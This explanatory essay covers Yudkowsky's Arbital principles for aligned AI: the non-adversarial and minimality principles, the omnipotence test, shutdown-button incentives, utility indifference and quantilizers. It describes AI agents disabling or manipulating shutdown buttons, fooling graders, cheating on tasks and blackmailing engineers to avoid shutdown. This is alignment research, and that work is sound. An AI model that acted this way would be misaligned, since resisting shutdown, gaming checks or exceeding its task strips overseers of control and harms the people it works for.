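# Yudkowsky's Arbital principles for designing aligned AI

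## The Arbital principles and the security mindset behind them

The Arbital principles are a small set of design rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote them between about 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. They belong to AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems whose operation leads to good outcomes. They mainly concern the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can reason at least as well as people across most domains. The principles cover which kinds of machine to build and which to avoid building, but don't specify an algorithm, and they are useful for judging more detailed proposals.

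Arbital's makers wanted a successor to Wikipedia. *What's up with Arbital?* recounts how the team tried to improve mathematical explanation and online debate and failed at both. Too few people would spend the time to write good explanations. By the time the project ended in 2017, Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment. The index page of the principles is undated, but related pages have dates. Yudkowsky started the parent page, *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), on 26 March 2015 and last updated it on 27 January 2017. His last edit to *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a short companion to the non-adversarial principle, is dated 18 January 2017 on LessWrong.

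The old site deteriorated until nobody could log in. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the LessWrong team worked with MIRI in early 2025 to move the public articles to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on alignment. An older mirror on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, also has them.

### What counts as a principle

*Principles in AI alignment*, Arbital's index page on the subject, defines a principle as something people want in a broad sense for the whole AI, and which has already informed narrower proposals for its parts. To qualify, it must have informed more than one specific design proposal, and more than one person must think it a good idea. Anything else is a "proposed principle", which its inventor may post under their own name. Broad wishes about AI are easy to come up with, and without this restriction the few that have shaped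 actual designs would get lost among them.

The index has four entries:

- **Non-adversarial principle:** never build a computation that tries to hurt us and then try to stop it.
- **Minimality principle:** the first AGI should save the world using the least amount of the least dangerous thinking.
- **Understandability principle:** the more people understand of what happens inside their AI, the safer they are.
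- **Separation from hyperexistential risk:** the AI's design should lie far from any design that could bring about something worse than death.

The omni test, short for omnipotence test, falls under the non-adversarial principle. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* describes it as a test of whether an AI would stay harmless or fail safely if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome.

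The non-adversarial principle affects how designers approach a suspend button. An AI with almost any goal will make less progress on it while switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. Under the principle, designers would try to remove that reason rather than guard the button against the AI. Utility indifference is a proposal for doing this by adjusting the AI's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. The minimality principle has also led to design ideas. One is mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Another, which Arbital calls behaviorism, is to keep the AI from modelling human minds in detail when its job is only engineering.

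These entry conditions test how influential a rule is, so a rule can pass them and still be wrong. The index names descendants only for non-adversarialism and minimality, and the list of principles was still unsettled when work on the site stopped. An outline in the source text of *AI alignment* lists non-adversarialism and minimality as "advocated basic principles" alongside "intrinsic safety" and "unreliable monitoring" (treat human monitoring as expensive and fragile), and puts transparency further down, among the design principles.

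### What the pages take for granted

Yudkowsky wrote for readers who had already accepted certain claims about minds and goals. One is orthogonality, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. A machine could be superb at physics and persuasion and care only about paperclips. Orthogonality is about which agents are possible, not which ones anybody is likely to build. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this distinction in an exchange with Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species or group is automatically nice. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan did find that premise plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build such AIs on purpose.

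In the Arbital pages, much of the argument that Caplan found missing comes from instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. According to those pages, almost any goal, whether diamonds, paperclips or human flourishing, implies subgoals such as rapid self-improvement and refusing to shut down. If that is right, even an AI that is indifferent rather than malicious can be dangerous.

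It also explains why corrigibility looks hard. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. If an AI expects correction to change its goals, its current goals give it a reason to avoid correction. Forbidding particular forms of resistance may not help much. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* traces the main difficulties to instrumental convergence together with "nearest unblocked strategy" behaviour, in which a capable planner whose route to a goal is blocked takes the most similar route that is still open.

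The remaining premise is that the first serious failure may be irrecoverable. LessWrong's *Minimality principle* warns that the AGIs following the first one could destroy the world six months later. Yudkowsky (2026) has since argued the general point at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, mostly with examples from engineering. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could repair faults after launch. In November 1982 an update meant to manage the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive nothing further, including a fix. The Mars Observer probe went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because propellant vapours had collected in its feed lines during eleven months in space, a condition that no test on Earth had reproduced.

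Yudkowsky rejects the objection that AI developers get many tries because they train and test systems all the time. He calls this a fallacy of composition, since a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times and still get only one chance to survive as a startup. That answers the general objection, but comparisons with space probes cannot show that AGI is the same sort of project. That part of the argument depends on instrumental convergence. Viking lost its antenna by accident, whereas an AI with a reason to avoid correction would be working to cause that kind of failure.

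### Making things fail

If some failures allow no second attempt, designers have to find them by thinking, and Yudkowsky took his method for this from computer security. In 2008, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier described a "security mindset". He wrote that good engineering involves thinking about how things can be made to work, while security involves thinking about how they can be made to fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

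MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* applied the same habit to AI. Suppose an AI only makes good predictions and gives text answers, choosing those it predicts will achieve the goal in the question. Such an AI could cause harm while working as specified, even though it sounds harmless. Viliam Bur imagined someone asking it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that death is near and unavoidable, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

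AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence, failed under the same sort of scrutiny. It maximizes a numerical reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its makers would train it by controlling that signal. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal itself. On Arbital's page about the AI safety mindset, now hosted by LessWrong, Yudkowsky stresses that this behavior follows from AIXI's formal specification and is not a malfunction.

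### Ordinary paranoia and removed assumptions

Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of the security mindset is MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from November 2017 in which a security professional, Coral, instructs a philanthropist, Amber. It begins by explaining why security differs from ordinary debugging. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, and a googol (10^100) of the 2^8000, or about 10^2400, possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input then has one chance in 10^2300 of being bad. At a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait for a bad one is about 10^2291 seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, but someone who understands the program may work one out in an afternoon.

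Amber concludes that the problem is facing a clever opponent. Coral partly agrees, but says the optimization matters more than the adversary. When something is selecting for strange states, their rarity no longer protects anyone. This distinction matters for AI because a powerful search process can select for those states without any hostility.

Yudkowsky then divides Schneier's mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is imagining attacks and blocking them. The deeper skill, which Amber suggests calling "deep security", is finding the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and removing them where possible.

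The worked example is password storage. A computer must check passwords, so a programmer stores them in a file, which an attacker might read. An ordinary paranoid programmer hides the file in a protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody gets into that part, perhaps through a bug in the special code that protects it. So the programmer encrypts the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to use it, so the key is on the machine too, and the attacker may steal both. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection, because the thefts are not independent. An attacker who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

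The better design stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. At login the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. An attacker who copies the file still has no password to type in, so the argument that the system is safe no longer assumes that nobody can read the disk. Engineers still add fallbacks, which are safeguards they don't expect to need. They protect the disk in case the hash function has a flaw, and they add a "salt", a random string joined to each password before hashing, so that an attacker cannot look up common passwords in a table prepared beforehand.

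Coral says security rests on a story about why the system is safe. The story should have as few assumptions as possible, though two true assumptions are better than one false one. Hunting for flaws can go on forever, as LessWrong's entry on the security mindset points out, and a secure system needs a positive argument. Coral builds one by restating hopes as neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two beliefs, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about 10^15 equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is about one in a thousand. The second belief breaks down further, into one attempt per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month of trying. That comes to under 800 billion attempts, which is within the trillion-try limit. A designer can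 then ask whether each belief is true.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI left to improve itself overnight. A colleague thought it unlikely that an AGI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. The system can measure its own improvement and, if it exceeds a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the progress. The speed then no longer matters, provided the measurement works. By the same reasoning, an AI should use only capabilities that an operator has approved. Relying on an operator to watch and press stop assumes that the operator can react before a disaster happens. The omni test similarly avoids relying on the assumption that the AI lacks the knowledge or power to do harm.

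All this takes extra time and has to start early. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that robustness can't be added to finished software. Coral estimates, as an optimistic minimum, that a novel secure project takes either 50 percent longer or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less.

### Where the analogy stops

Computer security assumes an intelligent adversary, but an AI will not be one if its designers succeed. The LessWrong page on the AI safety mindset says the two fields differ on this point, though it calls the condition a large "if". Scrutiny belongs in the design stage, when people ask whether the AI might find an unexpected way to get more of what it is built to pursue.

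With great effort, security professionals can protect files from other humans so well that a major government has to break into a house because it cannot read them over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks such security is unobtainable against an adversary as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and that nobody could know they had it. Human operators are also a weak point, since brains come with no security guarantees. This is a further reason for his rule that developers should never end up facing such an adversary, rather than treat a finished AI as an opponent to contain. The rule has no strong counterpart in computer security.

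### Disputes over the mindset

Some doubts concern Yudkowsky's account of security itself. Amber objects that hashing seems to differ from hiding keys only in degree, as a cleverer idea of the same kind. A reader who had recently taken a computer security course objected similarly in the discussion under the dialogue, arguing that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia probably lie on a continuum and that people can learn their way along it. The reader noted that exam scores in the course had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack should have produced two, and added that most insecure software comes from organizations without even ordinary paranoia. Coral replies in the MIRI dialogue that real-world categories are often fuzzy and that the distinction holds whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative. This seems right about designs, since a system that can recover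 its passwords differs from one that cannot, whoever thought of it. The reader's case is stronger on talent, because Yudkowsky offers little beyond personal impressions to support his claim that many people will never acquire the deeper skill.

Others on LessWrong have objected that working security professionals demand a proof of concept before they take a vulnerability seriously, while alignment researchers worry without one. But security professionals don't always wait for a proof of concept. Mozilla's developers treat crashes that show memory corruption as security flaws because they presume that someone could exploit a few of them with enough effort. Cryptographers held a conference on quantum-resistant codes in 2006, when the largest number quantum computers had factored was 15. However, Mozilla's developers base their presumption on thousands of earlier attacks that grew out of similar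 crashes, and alignment researchers had no comparable record when this argument took place.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argued against applying the security mindset to AI. Pope wrote that most human endeavours are unlike computer security, and that machine learning is strange enough for intuitions from other fields to mislead. Pope added that children are our only example of general intelligences acquiring values, and nobody would raise a child by the security mindset. Pope's main argument is that training an AI lacks the adaptive adversaries found in computer security. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, does not adapt to defeat an alignment technique, so a technique that produces an AI with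 acceptable values 99 percent of the time is close to a full solution. Users did try to trick the ChatGPT of early 2023 into breaking its rules, but the model was not trying to trick itself. Humans too would act badly under some inputs, such as torture, and Pope thinks what matters is whether a mind steers towards such inputs or away from them.

Coral's remark about optimization, made more than five years earlier, comes closest to an answer. Gradient descent is not an adversary, but it does select, and Hay's result about AIXI required no adversary, only a maximizer and a badly specified reward. How much this weakens Pope's argument depends on the system. AIXI is a maximizer by definition, but Pope denies that training a network to score well on an objective generally gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. The significance of the 99 percent figure also depends on the premise about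 irrecoverable failure. Developers could tolerate one bad system in a hundred if they could notice it and retrain, but not if the first one left them no chance to try again.

Pope accepts that a sufficiently catastrophic failure would itself create a hostile intelligence. Like Yudkowsky, he wants approaches that never create one, but they disagree about how hard that is. More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. This objection applies to the password example if the example is read as evidence about AI. As a lesson in method, the example only requires that designers can list what their safety argument assumes and that they are better off without some of those assumptions.

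## The non-adversarial principle and the omnipotence test

A safety plan that pits people against their own AI assumes that the people will win. The non-adversarial principle removes that assumption. In its broadest form on Arbital, it requires a design under which the operators and the AGI never come into conflict. Yudkowsky's argument for it treats an AI as something that searches through possible strategies for ones that achieve its goal. It runs as follows:

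1. Designers are responsible for every computation their AI runs. Even code that the AI rewrites is a consequence of the code they started with.
2. A search for ways to hurt people wastes computing power if it fails and may be disastrous if it succeeds.
3. Nobody can be confident that a search by something smarter than people will fail.
4. So designers should build an AI that doesn't run the search.

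To be confident that they had blocked every escape route, designers would have to think of every route. Yudkowsky imagines an isolated computer that sends mobile phone signals through the pattern of its memory accesses, but points out that this can't be a real surprise, since a person thought of it. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that mutates and selects designs to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites this as a simple example of a solution nobody foresaw. The search was far weaker than an AGI's and still surprised the people running it, though this doesn't prove that containment always fails.

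The argument also counts against the common repair of adding penalties for bad behaviour. An AI that gains by deceiving its programmers will look for methods that their definition of deception doesn't cover, just as a blocked planner takes the nearest open route. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

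### Fallbacks and the first line of defence

The non-adversarial principle allows designers to contain an AI, but their plan shouldn't depend on the containment. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells in case the core melts down, but no operator would plan a meltdown on the grounds that the shell will hold. Likewise, Yudkowsky wants designers to ask first how to build an AI that wouldn't try to do anything on the Internet even if it had access, and then to keep it offline anyway. If the AI does try to get out, they should be alarmed and look for the assumption that failed.

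Yudkowsky had held a version of this view for well over a decade. In "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude", an interlude in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he complained that people worry about AIs as they would about a resentful servant or a treacherous djinn, and so pile up safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He still wanted safeguards, and expected a friendly AI to help build them, because a programming error or a bit flipped by radiation might produce a mind that the AI itself would consider unfriendly.

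In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped for "unity of will" between the AI and an idealized altruistic human. The Arbital rule requires less, since an AI that never thought about its off-switch would comply even if it shared few of its makers' values.

### The shutdown button

A shutdown button shows how hard the rule is to follow. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it scores 1 if it succeeds. There is a 0.4 chance that someone presses the button first, which would leave it with 0. The robot can disable the button, but the effort subtracts 0.1 from its score. Its expected score is 0.6 if it leaves the button alone and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. It does this without any fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it has been shut down.

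Programmers might compensate the robot for shutting down. The table shows the robot's expected value for three amounts of compensation, assuming it can press the button itself without penalty.

| The robot's choice | Payment 0 | Payment 1 | Payment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disable the button | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Press the button itself | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

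If the reward for a press is 2, the robot presses its own button and nobody gets coffee. A robot that couldn't reach the button might instead do damage on purpose so that somebody would press it. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent has an incentive to prevent a press if the reward is too small and to cause one if it is too large.

With a reward of *c*, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 + 0.4*c*. This beats disabling the button once *c* exceeds 0.75, while pressing it becomes the best choice only when *c* exceeds 1. The gap between these thresholds exists only because disabling the button takes effort. If a more capable robot could disable it with an effort of 0.01, the reward would have to exceed 0.975. The easier manipulation gets, the more precisely the programmers have to match the reward to the value of the coffee.

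*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends deliberately building AIs whose final goal is to shut down. Such an AI would press its own off-button if given access to it. If it learned to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would also warn people about its new abilities. The paper treats manipulation of humans as the major challenge but argues that the problem is not so serious.

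The idea behind utility indifference matches the non-adversarial principle exactly. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an AI that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

A fixed payment doesn't stay exact for long, because an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose by shutting down. The payment therefore has to move with the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent first takes an action *a*, then the programmers press the button or don't, and then the agent acts again. *U_N* is its normal goal and *U_S* is a goal that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *U_N*. If somebody does, it receives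 *U_S* plus a payment:

*f(a)* = E[*U_N* | no press, *a*] − E[*U_S* | press, *a*]

E is the expected value. On average the *U_S* terms cancel, so an action is worth E[*U_N* | no press, *a*] whether or not anyone presses. The agent therefore has no incentive to change the odds of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the compensating term is fixed and the agent can only maximize *U_S*.

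That cancellation also makes the method fail. Our robot won't give up even 0.01 of utility to keep its button working, since 0.99 is less than 1. Suppose it builds a separate brewing machine, and making that machine obey the button would lower the robot's utility by 0.01. Let *U_S* be 0 if everything stops after a press and −100 if the machine keeps running. If the machine ignores the button, the payment rises to 1 − (−100) = 101, so after a press the robot receives −100 + 101 = 1. If the machine obeys the button, the robot receives 0.99. It therefore builds the machine that ignores the button, and would do so even if the −100 were minus a million. Soares and colleagues credit a later version by Armstrong with avoiding this failure, but that version leads agents to take bad gambles as if they held false beliefs.

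The agent also has a reason to manage the news. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[*U_N* | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. A more dangerous agent without access to the button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad outcome, so that its operators would press the button for it.

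Other attempts have had similar trouble. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent. The agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as though it had a 75 percent chance of winning. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with a narrower problem. They showed that Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns from rewards, doesn't teach the agent to avoid interruptions. A Q-learner values each situation by the best one it could reach next, and an interruption doesn't change which one that is. However, their agents could not modify themselves, so the work didn't address whether an agent would keep its own button working.

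No proposal in the 2015 paper met all five of its requirements: the agent shuts down on command, doesn't prevent the command, doesn't provoke it, builds only machines that also obey it, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. In 2019 Koen Holtman constructed an agent and proved that it meets such requirements, but only within stated boundary conditions. These results concern agents that maximize expected utility, and Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon that framework. Yudkowsky likewise called implementing the non-adversarial principle a major open problem. An AI that models the world well will tend to discover the shutdown button, because the button is part of the world, even if designers try to keep the AI from thinking about it.

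### The omnipotence test

Even a perfect button doesn't help if nobody can press it in time. The omni test, on an Arbital page Yudkowsky last updated in April 2016, addresses this by ignoring how powerful the AI is expected to be. If an AI might do something destructive once it knew everything and could bring about any outcome, Yudkowsky wants its designers to treat that as a bug now.

The omnipotence test is a way to find flaws in an AI's design, not a prediction that AI will become omnipotent. Yudkowsky compares it to NASA discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. The engineers wouldn't dismiss the problem just because the next such alignment was a century away, since the crash would show that the program mishandles some general case, and other situations might trigger the same fault. People sometimes misread the test as a measure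 of ability. One LessWrong writer defined superintelligent AI partly as AI that "almost passes the omnipotence test", and a commenter asked whether they meant an aligned superintelligence.

An AI fails the test if it relies on its operators to notice a sudden gain in ability and pause it. One that suspends itself, as in Yudkowsky's example of overnight self-improvement, can pass without knowing how to use unlimited power well, because it only has to detect that something strange has happened. The same reasoning favours lists of permitted plans over lists of forbidden ones. When many new options open up, most won't be on a list of forbidden plans and so would be allowed, whereas a list of permitted plans excludes them all until the users add more.

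In 2001, Yudkowsky had already ruled out any solution that relied on an AI having limited intelligence or believing false information. He does allow designers to use estimates of an AI's power when they design fallbacks. On Arbital, he recommends that they first assume every fallback will fail and make the AI safe without them. Then they should assume that the AI is unsafe despite this work, and add barriers that would hold against an AI of realistic strength, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

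### When one part outgrows another

A commenter on the omni test page asked whether safety also had to survive a harder case, in which one subsystem, or one AI among many, became omniscient while the others did not. A later participant calls him Paul, and he is almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who often debated Yudkowsky. Paul wrote that this kind of safety would be nice to have but was ambitious, and that he didn't expect large differences in power to arise without the AI systems noticing. He thought the decision to design for such differences should depend on how plausible they were. He anticipated the reply that a system that fails at a huge difference might also fail at a realistic one, but he didn't find it compelling where designers could say fairly precisely how much difference was safe.

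The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was an emphatic yes. He said designers should build the AI to detect when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, and then limit A or suspend the whole system. He asked what would otherwise keep such an AI safe. The later participant pointed out that Paul had called the scenario unlikely rather than safe.

So they disagreed about whether a safety argument may rest on a well-supported estimate. Yudkowsky's side asks for less than it first appears to, since the AI only has to stop when its parts are mismatched, not keep working safely. But whatever detects the mismatch is also part of the system, and A might outgrow it too. The detector would have to act while the gap was still small, and designers would need the kind of estimate Christiano had in mind to set its threshold.

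Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, introduced more general terms for these concerns in 2018. A proposal is *robust to scaling up* if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. It is *robust to scaling down* if it doesn't depend on the AI being strong enough, or at least fails gracefully when the AI is weaker than planned. It is *robust to relative scale* if it doesn't depend on subsystems being similarly powerful. His example of the last is an AI in which a suggester proposes plans and a verifier looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

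The omni test is an extreme check on scaling up, and an AI can pass it but still fail at lower levels of capability. Garrabrant describes an AI that takes only actions its model of humans would approve of. With perfect predictions it behaves well, but with poor ones its errors may multiply until it pursues something close to random. A shutdown-seeking AI could also pass the test and fail earlier. If it were omnipotent it would switch itself off at once, but it is most dangerous when it is strong enough to threaten people and too weak to reach its shutdown button.

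Garrabrant wanted to communicate the idea rather than insist on it, and he acknowledged that people might knowingly build an AGI that lacked the strongest form of robustness. One commenter replied that evidence can often settle questions of relative scale. Their own scheme needed to assume only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Another commenter worried about training both sides of an unequal game, because one side may improve faster than the other.

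### Agents that work for a grade

In 2022 Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, argued that a family of alignment proposals breaks the non-adversarial principle. In these designs an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor aims to get the highest score. Suppose people want diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The actor aims for high estimates, so if some plan would trick the grader into returning an enormous number, the actor prefers that plan to one that makes diamonds. This breaks the principle because the actor is trying to fool the grader, which is part of the same system.

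Turner illustrates this with two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. Then the second child's model of his mother begins to include her crush on the gym teacher, and he finds that plans to spend time near the gym get slightly better ratings. Much later, as a superintelligence, he looks for whatever argument or pattern of scribbles would make her give the highest possible rating, which the first child has no reason to do.

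The conflict remains even with a better grader. Anyone who picks the top-rated of many options tends to pick one that was rated too high, and the error is likely to grow with the number of options. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of that intelligence.

Like Pope, Turner doesn't assume that training an AI with scores makes it care about scores, so the argument concerns only what the finished agent is trying to do. Turner proposes agents that value diamonds directly and don't consider every possible plan. Critics on LessWrong answered that any agent with a planner searches for whatever its own values rate highly, including plans they rate highly by mistake. A defender of Turner's view replied that an agent that wants diamonds and knows its judgement is fallible has no reason to look for convincing fakes. That reply seems right for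 an agent that chooses what to think about as well as what to do. It doesn't settle whether training will produce such an agent, and Turner concedes that even this agent could fall for a trick set by someone else.

### Searches that nobody wrote

"Why not write different code instead?" is a fair question for a programmer. It is harder to put to the developers of current AI models, who choose data, objectives and a training procedure but don't write the model's strategies. Their choices still cause everything the model does, but that doesn't mean they know how to remove a search, or even that it exists.

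This matters in practice because AI agents already cheat in tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Researchers gave agents built on 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

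Presumably no developer wants an agent that cheats on its customers' tasks, so the high rates are evidence against reading the principle to mean that designers can simply decide what their AI will search for. The nearly eightyfold spread between models suggests that designers do have influence, but the models differ in too many ways to show which design choices mattered. Deleting a colleague's file is very different from trying to hurt people, but both can happen when an AI searches for ways to complete a task and finds some that its designers would have ruled out.

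Research at Anthropic comes closer to the shutdown problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, though nobody had programmed them to resist. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. On one test, training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas helped as much as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. The improvement also persisted through later reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96 percent of runs, but every Claude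 model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that evaluation.

This is the approach Yudkowsky recommended, in that the researchers changed what the model was inclined to do and did not merely block the blackmail. It also suggests that developers can do so without writing, or even locating, the computation responsible. But a perfect score measures only behaviour, so a model that never considers blackmail would get the same result as one that considers it and decides against it in every test. The non-adversarial principle is about the difference between those two models. Researchers would have to see what happens inside a model to tell which kind it is. They can't yet do that reliably, so some plan safeguards for models they assume to be misaligned.

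## Minimality and distance from outcomes worse than death

The minimality principle is meant to reduce how much dangerous thinking an AI does, even when its developers can't confirm that it never considers harming them. LessWrong's version starts from the premise that, while people are building the first AGI, each small increase in its power adds a little danger. The first AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent the AGIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world.

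Designers should minimize how much dangerous thinking the AGI does, which can differ from how many risky-looking things it does. By this standard, having the AGI persuade every government to ban AI might be worse than having it build microscopic machines, even though it would only send text. Persuasion on that scale would require the AGI to predict and steer human minds, while the machines might require only engineering.

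The same rule applies to the AGI's internal workings. If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, designers want the AGI to use it as little as possible. LessWrong's example is a search for ways to achieve a goal using strategies from every field of knowledge. Most routine searches could stay within one field, so an AGI designing a motor would consider mechanics and materials but not finance or psychology. Searches across all fields would be rare and visible to the programmers. Each would need permission in advance, and operators would check the results before the AGI continued.

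### Tasks large enough to matter

Making an AI safe is easy if it can be useless. LessWrong's page on pivotal acts gives Google Maps and a rock painted with "2 + 2 = 4" as examples. A pivotal act is an action, taken by the first aligned AGI, that is large enough to prevent later, unaligned AGIs from causing a catastrophe. The page formally defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Its central question for designers is which pivotal act would let them build a much safer AI that does that act and not certain others.

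The page uses a card game to illustrate its strict definition of "pivotal". Someone deals from a deck until an ace appears, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that doesn't. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Without a strict definition, researchers could justify almost any project by some indirect link to human survival. For instance, an AI that only proves theorems chosen in advance might advance mathematics, which might help with alignment, but the danger would remain.

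An AI that built a device to scan human brains and run them as software would come closer. If it ran fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, they would have about 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passed outside. They would no longer be racing anyone, though they might still fail.

Yudkowsky had in mind a Task AGI for such jobs, an AI built for limited tasks that its operators choose. In 2022 he wrote a long list of rules for one, as part of a novel he was co-writing. He announced it in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, where he challenged readers to write their own, and *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces his list. The first rule, made for moral reasons, is that the AI must not have conscious experiences. The second, "taskishness", is that a task should have limits in space, time, knowledge and effort. The list gives the example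 of an animated broom ordered to fill a cauldron. Unless someone specifies how long the cauldron must stay full, and that a 99.9 percent chance of its being full is as good as 99.99 percent, the broom has a reason to keep pouring until the workshop floods. The limits also apply to subtasks, so the AI stops searching for a strategy after five minutes even if it hasn't found one.

### Good enough instead of best

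Mild optimization limits how hard the AI searches. According to the 2022 list, the best solution to a problem tends to be extreme in some respect. Pushing one quality to an extreme also pushes others to extremes, which makes something more likely to break.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalized the idea mathematically in 2016. Her "quantilizer" needs a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random. Suppose the distribution consists of a million equally likely plans, one of which would cause a disaster that the ranking doesn't account for. If that plan ranks first, a maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 keeps the top 10,000 plans, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

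In general, an action with probability *p* under the trusted distribution has a probability of at most *p*/*q* under the quantilizer. So for any measure of harm *h* that is never negative:

E[*h* | quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*h* | trusted distribution]

This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how to measure harm. But people do have to be right about the distribution. If one plan in a hundred were disastrous, *q* = 0.01 would allow a disaster every time. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. An AI that quantilizes ten decisions in a row, each with *q* = 0.01, can make a harmful sequence up to 100^10 times as likely, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Choosing one plan for the whole job avoids this problem, but it requires a distribution of whole plans that people trust.

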